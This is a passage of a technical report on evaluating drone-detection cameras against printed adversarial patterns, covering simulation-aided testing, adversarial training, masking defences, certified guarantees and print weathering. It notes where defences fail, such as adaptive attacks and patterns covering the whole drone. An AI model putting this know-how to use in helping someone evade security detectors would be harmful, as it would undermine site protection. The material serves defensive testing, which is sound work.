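| 0.8 | 205 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 360 | 1,026 |

More simulations therefore help very little when the correlation is low. The tester would do better to improve the simulator.

### What tests of the method have found

The published tests involve self-driving cars and robots, and none includes an adversarial pattern. Luo and colleagues used recordings of real drives through intersections and simulated reconstructions of the same scenes to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle. They combined 138 pairs of real and simulated results, which had a correlation of 0.995, with 781 further simulations. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Real drives alone would have required 807 samples for the same precision.

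A simulated drone trial is unlikely to come close to that correlation. The car simulator started from a recording of each drive, and distance varies smoothly, but whether a detector misses a drone can depend on a tiny change in a score near its threshold.

The same team got almost no benefit from simulation with a four-legged robot. They measured how accurately it followed speed commands, using 200 pairs of real and simulated results and 400 further simulations. The correlation between the real and simulated results was only 0.07, so the variance fell by just 0.3%. They then used some of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command. With 50 training pairs, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.62.

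The paper equates the gain from this model with 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. By the paper's formula, the method needs 145 pairs, apart from training, to match 200 real tests. Adding the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, a saving of only five tests. The reported variances also imply a gain of only about 6%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related method of the same name, which combines a small set of measurements with many machine predictions. It measures the predictions' average error on the cases with real results, then uses that error to correct the average of all the predictions. The basic form is equivalent to setting β to 1, and later versions adjust this weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for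 any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this idea to a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested two control programs, one trained on a single task and one general-purpose, with 60 paired trials in each experiment. Scores ran from 0 for failing to grasp the object to 1 for completing the task:

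| Experiment | Average real score | Average simulated score, same cases | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task program | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General program, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General program, three easier positions | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | None |

In the experiment with the easier positions, the simulated average was within about five points of the real one, but the simulations didn't improve the estimate because their failures didn't predict which real trials would fail. The variance of the differences between real and simulated scores was 0.029, twice the variance of the real scores. The single-task program's simulated average was slightly further from the real one, yet its simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by a quarter. A tester should therefore judge a simulator by how well it matches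 individual trials as well as by its average.

Pairing also helped less than the drop in variance alone would suggest. For the single-task program, it roughly halved the variance but narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. One likely reason is that the study's intervals were designed to remain valid for small samples, which makes them wider than the usual approximations.

Badithela and colleagues also simulated each trial from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the results. A drone tester could do the same with small changes in position and tilt, because nobody can record a flight precisely enough to reproduce it.

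Matching every flight may be impractical. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a model on other data, such as simulations or tests of earlier software versions, to predict the result of each new case. They then used a limited set of real results to correct the predictions. The largest reduction in variance was 38.4%, which would make 100 trials as informative as about 162, but that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real trials. The method also reduced variance consistently with 100 trials on a real robot arm.

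This could be useful when a supplier retrains a detector. The tester can run the new version on old recordings, but a pattern computed against that version must be printed and flown. Results from earlier patterns might reduce how many new flights are needed, as long as those flights and any additional scenes used in the estimate represent conditions at the site.

### Where the correction fails

Rare misses are the hardest case. If the true miss rate is 1%, 100 flights have a 37% chance of including no misses. The correlation is then undefined, and the usual variance formula gives an interval of zero width around a miss rate of zero. The tester has to fall back on the upper bound of 3% for 100 trials without a miss.

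Even with a few real misses, simulation may add little. If the real miss rate is 1% and the simulated rate is 10%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even when every real miss is also a simulated miss. At that correlation, 100 real flights combined with simulation give at most the precision of 110 real flights alone. The tester may get a higher correlation by using the simulated confidence score for G instead of a simulated hit or miss, while still counting real misses for F.

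A correlation estimated from only a few pairs is uncertain. If 20 pairs show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs roughly from 0.2 to 0.8, so the 20 flights could be worth anywhere from 21 to 62. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of prediction-powered inference. With n pairs, the correlation must exceed 1 / √(n/2 − 2) for the method to help. This threshold is 0.35 for 20 pairs, 0.19 for 60 and 0.14 for 100.

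Underestimating the uncertainty is more dangerous than saving too few flights. When Badithela and colleagues tried the control-variate method on artificial data with 100 pairs, some of its confidence intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, and adding simulations made the problem worse. The intervals from the researchers' own method remained reliable.

*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training robots, uses a safeguard that testers could adopt. The safeguard switches off the correction when an uncertainty interval for the link between the two sources includes zero, or when the correction fails to reduce the variance. Testers should write such a rule into the plan before the flights, because choosing the method after seeing the results could favour the answer someone wants.

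A simulator may also omit an important condition, such as glare from a wet, glossy print. If the physical flights include wet prints as often as they would occur at the site, the corrected estimate remains sound, although the simulator's errors make it less precise. If all the flights take place in dry weather, neither the simulated nor the physical data include the glare, so no statistical correction can account for it.

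The flights therefore have to represent the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. Luo, Yang and colleagues note that their analysis assumes this, but that real test programmes often concentrate on unusual or dangerous cases. If testers fly mostly at long range, they need to reweight the results to match the site's normal mix of ranges.

The control-variate method estimates average performance across the normal mix of conditions. Even a perfect average wouldn't show how a detection system performs against an intruder who picks the worst moment, and Luo, Yang and colleagues leave worst-case measures to future work. A tester can apply the method separately to each band of distance and light, but each band then needs enough pairs of simulated and physical trials.

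Testing patterns in the same simulator used to compute them causes a different problem. The attacker's software keeps any change that lowers the detector's score there, including changes that exploit unrealistic reflections or edges. Choosing the best of many patterns further inflates the measured success rate. If 50 patterns all had a true simulated success rate of 20%, and the tester tried each on 100 independent cases, the best would show a rate of about 29% by chance. Retesting it on fresh simulated cases would remove that error, but not effects that exist only in the simulator.

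The bias can also make a detector look safer than it is, because the software may discard a pattern that works poorly in the simulator but would work well outdoors. Patterns computed from the site's own images avoid this bias, and the tester can check rendered patterns in a second simulator. Each new pattern needs its own paired flights, because a correlation measured with ordinary panels or older patterns may not hold for one that exploits the simulator's errors.

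## Defences and certified guarantees for object detectors

If trials show that a pattern can hide a drone, the site can retrain its detector or add software that removes suspect areas from each image. Both approaches have done well in tests, but a better attack could still defeat either one. A certified guarantee proves that no attack within a stated set will succeed, but those published so far cover few objects and need a lot of computing. Almost all the evidence concerns pedestrians and everyday objects, and most studies report average precision instead of miss rates at a fixed threshold.

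### Training the detector on patterns

Adversarial training teaches a detector to find objects despite patterns computed to fool it. During training, software adds these patterns to the images and recomputes them as the detector improves.

*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, combines two kinds of change to the training images. It puts a patch at a random place on about half of the objects, divides the patch into small squares, and keeps the half of the squares to which the detector is most sensitive. It also alters the whole image very faintly. The training takes about as long as ordinary training, and the finished detector runs no slower.

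Tests of the method on Faster R-CNN used attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector. Against a patch on a person, the method raised average precision from 37.3% with ordinary training to 77.6%. Against two designs that cover a person's clothes, it raised average precision from 0.2% to 60.2% and from 0.3% to 56.4%. On photographs without a pattern, average precision fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%.

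Robustness depends heavily on the choice of training patterns. Training on square patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4% against the patch attack, no better than ordinary training. Adding the faint changes raised this to 72.8%, and selecting the sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. In a version with fewer, larger squares, doubling the width of the training patch lowered average precision from 78% to 63% against the patch attack and from 51% to 25% against one of the clothing designs. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. A supplier therefore can't prepare a detector for fully camouflaged drones just by covering the training drones completely.

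The gains also varied between detectors. With the same two clothing designs, average precision after training was 55% and 26% for the FCOS detector, and 17% and 57% for DN-DETR. The study includes no YOLO model, although many drone detectors are based on YOLO. Its physical evidence is four videos of people in patterned clothes, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. A retrained drone detector still needs physical trials. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printed patterns are usually weaker, but the camouflage trials on model cars showed that the ranking of patterns can change once they are printed.

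### Finding and masking the pattern

A masking defence leaves the detector alone and changes the image instead. It searches for an area that looks like a patch, paints it over, usually in black, and passes the result to the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine unproved defences, most of which work this way, on eleven pedestrian detectors. The table shows average precision for six of them, with the clean results from their supplement:

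| Defence | What it searches for | Average under attack | Lowest under attack | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | – | 93% |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce | 77% | 56% | 89% |
| PAD | Areas that differ from their surroundings | 76% | 41% | 91% |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training images | 76% | 47% | 93% |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 72% | 30% | 87% |
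| SAC | Patches like those in its training images | 61% | 21% | 93% |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense detail | 59% | 19% | 88% |

NutNet and LGS lower average precision on clean images partly because they mistake background for patches. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a live alarm because a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time. SAC was the fastest defence, and NutNet was also among the faster ones.

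A supplier's figures for how accurately its software locates patches are poor evidence of protection. NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than the other defences, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Large patches were easier to find than small ones, yet the defences were less effective against them. One likely reason is that painting over a large patch also removes more of the person from the image.

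The defences helped least against patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a photograph of a dog. These were weaker attacks to begin with, leaving average precision at 71% to 73% without any defence, compared with 34% to 44% for three more conspicuous designs. SAC barely improved average precision against the natural-looking patches, and PAD raised it by 10 to 13 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these patches escape because they are too unlike the ones the defences had learned from. Many people had assumed that the reason was a lack of fine detail, but the study found little difference in fine detail between these patches and the others.

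Results from retraining on a more varied collection support that explanation. Average precision with SAC rose from 4% to 71% against a patch design left out of the collection. But another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18% to 22%, and NAPGuard fell from 52% to 44% when it was retrained on a smaller, older collection. A buyer should therefore ask which patterns a defence was trained on and test it with others.

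None of these tests involved drones. A small drone against a plain sky differs sharply from its surroundings, as a patch does, so a masking defence might erase the drone itself. A tester should check this on clean footage before trying any attack.

### Masking defences under adaptive attack

The attacks behind the figures in the table did not take the defence into account. Such figures can be misleading, as earlier work on classifiers, models that give a whole image one label, had shown. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most defences that alter the image before the classifier processes it.

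When Zheng and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, SAC failed easily and PAD held up relatively well. They also expected Jedi to hold up, because an attacker has to remove the dense detail that Jedi searches for, which weakens the patch.

Li and colleagues found that the performance of masking defences depends on how much of the object the pattern covers. Under an adaptive patch attack, average precision was 64% with Jedi, 57% with SAC and 47% with NAPGuard, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. (They call SAC the best of the defences that don't retrain the detector, but Jedi scores higher in their table.) Against the two designs that cover the clothes, none of the three exceeded 2.3%. Masking helps little there because painting over the pattern also paints over the person. A fully camouflaged drone would present the same problem.

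Li and colleagues didn't test PAD or NutNet, the two defences with the highest averages in the table, so their results don't show whether these would also have failed. On present evidence, adversarial training is the more promising choice against patterns that cover most of an object. It is also easier to test, since a white-box attack on the retrained detector is already an adaptive attack.

### A vote among noisy copies

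A defence that survives every attack tested may still fail against a new one. A certified guarantee rules this out for a stated set of perturbations by proving that none of them can alter a given output.

Randomised smoothing can prove that a faint change to an image won't change the label a classifier gives it. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to every pixel of each, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common label. A faint change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

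Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the proportion of noisy copies that get the winning label. The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. If an attacker changes the image by an amount δ, the value of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most δ. The winning label keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. The label is therefore safe against every change smaller than the radius

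R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, a label that wins 90% of the copies has a radius of 0.32, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 0.58. The software can try only a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate of p, and the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in all three colour channels is a change of about 1.7. Even a radius of 0.58 therefore covers only faint changes, and a visible patch lies far outside it.

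### The median position of a box

A detector's output includes the coordinates of a box, which are numbers and can't be decided by majority vote. Averaging them gives a weak guarantee. Suppose the left edge of a box could lie anywhere in an image 1,920 pixels wide, and its average position over the noisy copies is pixel 960. With σ = 0.25 and an allowed change of 0.25, the proof for averages guarantees only that the attacked average lies between about pixel 305 and pixel 1,615. The range is this wide because the proof has to allow for a few copies with wildly different values.

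Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. If the allowed change is ε, the median of the attacked outputs must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ).

With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, these are Φ(−1) and Φ(1), or the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the left edge falls below pixel 955 in 15.9% of the noisy copies and above pixel 966 in another 15.9%, no allowed change can move the median outside the range from 955 to 966. This range is narrower when the edge's position varies less across the noisy copies.

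A detector may return three boxes for one noisy copy and four for the next, in a different order, so the software groups the boxes by class and image region, sorts them by position, and fills gaps with placeholders. It then calculates a range for each coordinate and for the class. To check a box, it tries all sixteen combinations of the extreme coordinates and finds the one that fits the true box worst. The detection is certified if even that combination has an intersection over union above 0.5 and the class can't change.

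This strong guarantee covers both the position and the class, but few detections qualify for it. Chiang and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with σ = 0.25 and an allowed change of 0.36. Average precision without an attack fell from 49% to about 32%, and certified average precision was about 4%. To get these results, they had to remove most of the added noise from each copy before detection. Without that step, the two figures were 9% and 0.4%.

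The actual robustness may be much better than the guaranteed 4%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by only 1.1%, which the researchers take as a sign that the guarantee is too cautious. But the attack may also have been too weak, since it was brief and the detector uses so much randomness. The method also runs the detector 2,000 times per image, so a single camera at 30 frames per second would need 60,000 runs every second.

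### Guarantees against a patch

A guarantee against patches must hold for arbitrary changes within a limited area of the image. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) provided the first such guarantee for object detectors. The method runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object.

Each feature in the second model depends on only a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows touch it. If the patch is p pixels wide and the windows are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. For example, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most 8 features in each direction when the windows are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart. The model then combines the features in a way that limits the influence of the corrupted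 ones. If the model finds signs of an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

For a certified object, DetectorGuard guarantees either a box on part of the object or an alert. It doesn't guarantee the correct class, and an alert doesn't show which object caused it. An alert may still be enough to make a guard look at the picture, but many alerts would be false. On VOC, a public set of everyday photographs, the method raised an alert on 5.2% of clean images. At 25 frames per second, that rate would produce more than one false alert every second.

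*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) guarantees an actual detection. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, each with a different side blacked out, which gives 120 masked copies. Whatever the patch's shape, some lines normally miss it, so at least one copy hides it completely. The attacker cannot influence that copy, so if the detector finds the object in the part still visible, no patch design can prevent the detection.

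The software then has to merge the results, because it may have found the same object in dozens of copies. It deletes a box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. The remaining boxes go into groups, and each group becomes one larger box. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box on the full image that causes the software to delete the good one. The proof limits the damage, because the false box must then cover at least this share of the object:

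(0.6 × area of the good box − area of the good box outside the object) / area of the object.

If an object has an area of 100 and the good box has an area of 50 and lies entirely inside the object, any box that displaces the good box must cover at least 30% of the object. If 20 of the good box's 50 units of area lie outside the object, the guaranteed minimum falls to 10%. If 30 or more lie outside, there is no guarantee.

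To certify an object, the tester repeats this check for every possible position of a patch of a given size. The main results count an object as certified if a box of the right class is guaranteed to overlap it, even slightly. That box may cover only a corner of the object, and it may also be far too large. It would probably be good enough to raise an alarm, but it might be too inaccurate to steer a camera.

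The certification also requires the object's true position, which a tester knows for labelled test images but an installed system doesn't. A certified recall of 18% means that 18% of the objects in the test images are safe from the stated patch, but a guard can't use that figure to determine whether the same guarantee holds for the drone now in front of the camera.

### How much the guarantees cover

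The table compares the three methods. The patch results use the YOLOR detector on VOC, with one square patch that covers 1% of the image and can be anywhere, including on the object. Median smoothing was tested on a harder set of photographs, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | What it certifies | Certified result | Average precision on clean images | Cost per image |
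|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | A well-placed box and its class, against faint changes | Average precision of 4% | 49% before, 32% after | 2,000 runs |
| DetectorGuard | A box on part of the object, or an alert | 12% of objects | 94% before, 93% after | About twice the usual time |
| ObjectSeeker | A box of the right class on part of the object | 18% of objects | 94% before, 93% after | 121 runs |

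Xiang and colleagues measured certified recall with the detector set to find 80% of the objects in clean images. Out of 100 objects, ObjectSeeker would find about 80 without an attack and certify 18 of them. An attacker might be able to hide the other 62.

The position of the patch makes a large difference. ObjectSeeker certified 59% of objects against a patch far from them, 47% against one close by and 18% against one over the object. The first two figures could matter at a perimeter if a pattern is left on the ground. An intruding drone carries its pattern with it, so the 18% is the relevant figure.

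Defending against several patches is harder still. With two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image and allowed on the object, certified recall was 5%. Even this figure is not fully proven, because the researchers checked only about one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions on 200 images. Each additional patch also multiplies the number of masked copies, and a quadcopter can carry separate patterns on its body and arms.

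Defending against a single patch requires many runs of the detector, but they can happen in parallel, which makes speed less of an obstacle. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker processed VOC images in 40 milliseconds each, or 25 per second. Xiang and colleagues also mention shrinking the images to save time, but this would remove detail needed to detect a distant drone.

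Certified methods look worse than masking defences when both face the same attack. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, one common patch attack left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 32%. Average precision was 69% with ObjectSeeker and 68% with DetectorGuard, which are both certified, and 87% with NutNet, which uses masking. But the attackers hadn't adapted the patch to NutNet, whereas a certificate holds against any patch of the stated size. A site could reasonably prefer the defence with the higher measured precision, provided that it also withstands an adaptive attack.

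### Why small drones are hard to certify

A square patch that fills 1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame is 144 pixels on a side. The drone in the earlier example, seen through the 2-degree lens at 300 metres, is 64 pixels wide. The patch used in the published tests could therefore cover the whole drone and much of the sky around it. Any mask that hid the patch would also hide the drone, so certified recall for such a drone would be zero. A drone test would need to define patch size relative to the drone instead of the image.

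Suppose instead that the patch covers the middle half of the drone's width. A useful line must cross the drone without touching the patch, which leaves a strip at most 16 pixels wide on one side. The detector must then recognise a drone from the end of an arm and a rotor. At 1 kilometre, where the whole drone is 19 pixels wide, the strip is at most 5 pixels wide, so recognition seems very unlikely.

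The spacing of the lines is also a problem. Thirty vertical lines across 1,920 pixels are about 62 pixels apart, so many miss a small drone altogether. Spacing the lines 4 pixels apart in both directions would solve this, but the software would then need about 1,500 masked copies per frame. Cutting out a small area around the drone and drawing the 30 lines there would take less computation. Radar could supply the drone's position, but the camera's own detector couldn't, because the pattern might make it report the wrong place. Neither solution widens the remaining strip of drone.

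This method is better suited to people at a fence. A person 50 metres from the wide camera is about 129 pixels tall, so three or four of the horizontal lines cross the body. If the pattern is on a jacket, a line at the waist leaves both legs visible, which may well be enough for detection.

If the pattern covers the whole drone, no masking method can give a guarantee, because any masked copy of the image that hides the pattern also hides the drone. The proof assumes that the attacker can give each pixel any colour, including the exact colour of the sky behind it. No camera could find a drone that matched the sky perfectly, but real paint can't do that from every direction and in every light. Xiang and colleagues accept that their guarantee is too cautious because it ignores the limits of printing and lighting. A narrower perturbation set might allow a guarantee for more drones, but someone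 would have to show that real printed patterns stay within it.

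## Whether certified guarantees hold for printed and weathered patterns

A certified guarantee applies to images, and ink, light, air and the camera lens alter a printed pattern before it reaches the detector. The guarantee holds for a real drone only if the image of the patterned drone differs from a certified clean image by a change within the perturbation set, meaning the changes the guarantee covers. A visible print almost never meets this condition when the guarantee limits total pixel change. When the guarantee covers a patch, even a faded print can meet the condition, but only if the pattern and any other changes it causes in the image stay inside the stated region.

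### The clean image that nobody sees

Let x be a clean image and P(x) the set of all images that the allowed changes can produce from it. If x passes the certification check, the guaranteed output provably holds for every image in P(x). A site can rely on this during an intrusion only if x passes the check and the camera's actual frame, x′, belongs to P(x).

But x is a hypothetical picture, the one the camera would have taken at the same instant if the drone had carried a plain surface. It would have the same haze, sensor noise and position in the frame as x′, so ordinary variation in these doesn't break the guarantee, and only differences that the pattern causes count. Because x was never taken, nobody can run the check on it or measure how far x′ is from it.

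Published studies report certified recall on clean test images, and the result depends heavily on which images they use. When Xiang and colleagues combined ObjectSeeker with the Swin detector, certified recall against a patch on the object was 22.5% on the VOC photographs and 11.7% on COCO, a harder public set. Part of the drop comes from the settings, at which the detector found 80% of the clean objects on VOC and 60% on COCO. Neither certified recall figure predicts the result at an airfield.

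A site can calculate certified recall on its own clean drone footage, but the result is a statistical estimate. If 18 of 100 independent encounters pass, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 27%.

Some methods can work without the clean image, because patch changes are reversible. If a patch turns the clean image x into x′, another patch in the same place would turn x′ back into x. So if the software can prove that no single patch anywhere could change its answer for x′, its answer for x must be the same.

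*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary masking methods for classifiers can't provide this proof when an attack succeeds. If the clean image x passed the check, every masked copy of x gets the correct label. One of the masks completely hides the patch in the attacked image x′, so that masked copy is identical to a copy of x and also gets the correct label. But the full image x′ gets the wrong label. Because the labels disagree, x′ fails the check, so a guard has no proof in the cases where it would be wanted.

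MRCert solves the problem by using up to four masks at once and applying different checks to images that seem clean and images that seem patched. On ImageNet, a large public set of photographs, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on images with a patch 16 pixels wide, where an earlier method failed completely. The extra masks require a lot of computation. With 30 masks, the check on a clean image alone would involve about 4,500 masked copies, counting every combination of up to three.

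MRCert works only for classifiers, so it can't yet certify that a detector has found a drone. It also assumes that every image is either clean or a clean image with one patch added. Zhou and colleagues' proofs depend on this assumption, but the software can't check it. A run-time certificate could therefore be wrong for an image of a quadcopter with patterns on two of its arms.

### A print is far too large a change for smoothing

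The smoothing methods protect an output against every change up to a certain length. By the measure given in the previous section, a change of size a to n pixels in all three colours has the length

a × √(3n).

A printed patch that covers 20 by 20 pixels and alters each colour value by 0.5 makes a change of length 0.5 × √1,200, or 17.3. A change in light that brightens a whole 640 by 640 pixel image by 0.05 has a length of 0.05 × √1,228,800, or about 55. The guarantee that Chiang and colleagues calculated for YOLOv3 covers only changes of length up to 0.36.

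| Change to the image | Length | Multiple of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 20 by 20 pixels, altered by 0.5 | 17.3 | 48 |
| Image of 640 by 640 pixels, brightened by 0.05 | 55 | 154 |
| Difference between two such images of the same scene, each with sensor noise of 0.01 | 16 | 44 |
| Dark block 20 pixels high, moved 10 pixels sideways against a sky 0.5 brighter | 17.3 | 48 |

The last three rows involve no attack. They matter if a supplier certifies a stored photograph and claims that the guarantee also covers live video of the same scene. Even two consecutive frames from a camera that hasn't moved may differ too much for the guarantee to hold.

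To stay within 0.36, the patch could alter each colour by only 0.010, or less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. A brightness change across the whole image could be only about a twelfth of one step. This guarantee would cover a print only after it had faded until it was almost indistinguishable from the plain surface, and by then it would probably be harmless.

Adding more noise to the copies extends the guarantee, but not nearly enough. If a classifier gave 99.9% of the noisy copies the same label, it would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.6 to reach a radius of 17.3. The whole range from black to white is 1, so that much noise would make any object unrecognisable.

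The detector may still catch the drone, but trials have to show whether it does. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that simply enlarging the perturbation set doesn't help, because a set large enough to include the real picture would also include an enormous number of pictures that no camera could take. The bounds would then be too loose to prove anything.

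### Why ink and fading don't matter inside a patch region

A guarantee against patches covers any content within the stated region, so it does not depend on whether the printer reproduced the colours correctly or whether the print has since been bleached by the sun or soiled. If the clean image passes the check and the print stays inside the region, the guarantee holds for a new print and for one that has spent two years outdoors.

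The shape of the print is also fairly easy to deal with. A guarantee for a rectangle covers every shape that fits inside it, so a tester can draw a rectangle around an irregular pattern and use the guarantee for that rectangle. Xiang and colleagues tested rectangles that each filled 1% of the image, with proportions ranging from 16 times as wide as high to 16 times as high as wide. Certified recall against a patch on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

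Size is harder to settle in advance because a patch covers more pixels as the drone approaches. With the 2-degree lens, a panel half as wide as the 0.35-metre drone covers 32 pixels at 300 metres and 64 pixels at 150 metres. A certificate for a 32-pixel patch would no longer cover this panel once the drone came closer than 300 metres. The certificate should therefore define the patch size as a share of the drone, or the tester should repeat the check in each distance band.

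A pattern over the whole drone defeats any guarantee of this kind, as the previous section explained, and several separate patterns can too. A single rectangle containing all the strips that Woo and Lee tested around cars would also contain the car. On a quadcopter with a sticker on each arm, the rectangle would contain almost the whole aircraft.

Alternatively, a guarantee can cover a stated number of patches. Zheng and colleagues point out that certified defences need explicit limits on the number and size of patches. In their tests with one, two and three patches, ObjectSeeker's measured performance declined less than that of most other defences. This result is useful, but it measures performance against one kind of attack and is not a guarantee. An approver should ask whether a supplier's figure is a guarantee or a test result.

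### Changes outside the region

The proof also requires that the pattern change no pixels outside its region. This condition holds when software pastes the patch into an image, but in a real camera the pattern can affect pixels well beyond its edge.

Blur is the simplest case. If the drone's movement blurs a 32-pixel-wide patch over 11 pixels, the patch affects 42 pixels. On a 64-pixel drone with the patch in the middle, the clean strip on each side shrinks from 16 pixels to 6, because the patch blurs 5 pixels into it from one side and the sky 5 pixels from the other. The guarantee can still hold if the tester enlarges the region the patch is assumed to affect to 42 pixels, but the detector then has to recognise the drone from even less of its clean area.

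A thin printed sticker casts no shadow, but a raised panel can darken the drone's arms below it. It helps if the clean image x shows the same drone with a plain panel of the same size, because the panel's shadow and weight then affect both images and only the printed design differs. The resulting guarantee covers the choice of design on that panel, but not the choice between a panel and no panel, which needs a separate test.

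Video compression is the hardest case. Encoders divide each frame into blocks and build many of them from parts of earlier frames, so a pattern can affect neighbouring blocks and later frames. A detailed pattern also uses more data, which can leave less for the rest of the picture. No fixed margin around the patch is certain to contain these effects. A site relying on a patch guarantee should therefore run the detector on the uncompressed picture, preferably inside the camera. Automatic exposure creates a similar problem if a bright pattern fills enough of the frame to make the camera darken everything else.

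The pattern doesn't cause dirt on the camera lens, so the dirt would appear in both x and x′ and wouldn't break the guarantee. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a set of tools for testing camera-based navigation, imitates mud, dust and water on a lens by adding dark, out-of-focus spots that stay in the same place from frame to frame. Such spots hide parts of the drone and would probably reduce the number of clean images that pass the check. The site should therefore calculate certified recall with a lens as dirty as its maintenance schedule allows.

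To measure the spill directly, a tester can fix the drone to a mast and photograph it with the plain panel and then with the pattern. The tester then runs both pictures through the site's normal processing and subtracts one from the other. Repeated pictures of the plain panel show how much the frames vary without the pattern. If the pattern adds a clear difference outside the stated region, the region is too small. Finding no such difference doesn't prove the region is large enough for every pattern, so the tester should include designs with strong contrast and fine detail, which are the most likely to disturb the processing.

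### How a print weathers

Where no guarantee applies, the condition of the print affects how well the attack works. Sunlight breaks down colourants, often faster in some inks than in others, so a print can change hue as it fades. Dust lowers contrast and covers fine detail. Water can darken a surface and make it shinier. Wind and vibration lift the edges, and pieces eventually come off.

No published study seems to have aged an adversarial print and then retested it on a detector. The closest is *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which studies an attack on traffic signs using an ink that should stay almost invisible until the attacker triggers it. The study tracked the ink's transparency for up to five days and found that the marks gradually became more visible, although people and cameras in passing vehicles still couldn't see them. It then adjusted the attack to allow for this change. Five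 days is a short time for an outdoor print, and the measurements show how well the ink stayed hidden, not whether an ordinary coloured pattern still fools a detector after a year.

Related experiments suggest that fading alone may not make a pattern ineffective. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) added the same amount to every colour value of a patch, and the patch's success rate in physical tests stayed almost the same. Blurring the patch's fine texture reduced the rate considerably. A film of dust or a smeared print might therefore weaken an attack more than a uniform change of colour.

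However, the experiment covers only uniform shifts in brightness, which is not how real patterns fade. If a pattern has dark cells with a brightness of 0.2 and light cells at 0.8, adding 0.1 to both keeps the difference at 0.6. If each cell instead fades halfway towards white, the values become 0.6 and 0.9, and the difference falls to 0.3.

Glare can temporarily remove a pattern's effect. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a patch printed on ordinary paper and filmed indoors among everyday objects, with the camera's exposure fixed. When the light was raised until parts of the image were pure white, the detector did as well as it did without the patch. Dimming the light made little difference. Sun on a wet, shiny print might have a similar effect, but only while the angle is right, and overexposure can also hide a pale drone against a bright sky.

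Wear can help the attacker too. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that computes realistic damage for traffic signs. More severe damage fooled the recognition model more often, and the researchers chose a strength at which about 98% of attacks succeeded. Random scratches are far less likely than computed ones to fool a model, but some worn surfaces do, so a tester can't assume that wear only weakens a pattern. The uneven fading of inks is another reason to doubt that assumption, because the choice of hues strongly affected the attack in the decal study.

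Inspectors may also find it hard to tell a weathered surface from an attack. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* cites work by Deng and colleagues, who made a patch for aerial images look like rust.

For an approval decision, new prints matter most, because an intruder can print a pattern and fly it the same day, before it fades. Ageing matters more at the perimeter, where a pattern might stay on a parked vehicle or on the ground for months. It also matters during testing, because the colours of a print flown for several weeks may no longer match those the tester measured at the start.

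### An ageing test

The tester makes several copies of the pattern, the size-matched control and a colour chart, all on the same material. One set stays in the dark as a reference. Another goes into a weathering chamber, which speeds up ageing with strong light, heat and water spray. A third set goes on an outdoor rack at the site. The chamber gives results sooner, but it can't reproduce local dust, exhaust or bird droppings, and a month in it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months outdoors. The outdoor set shows whether the chamber produced the kind of damage that occurs at the site.

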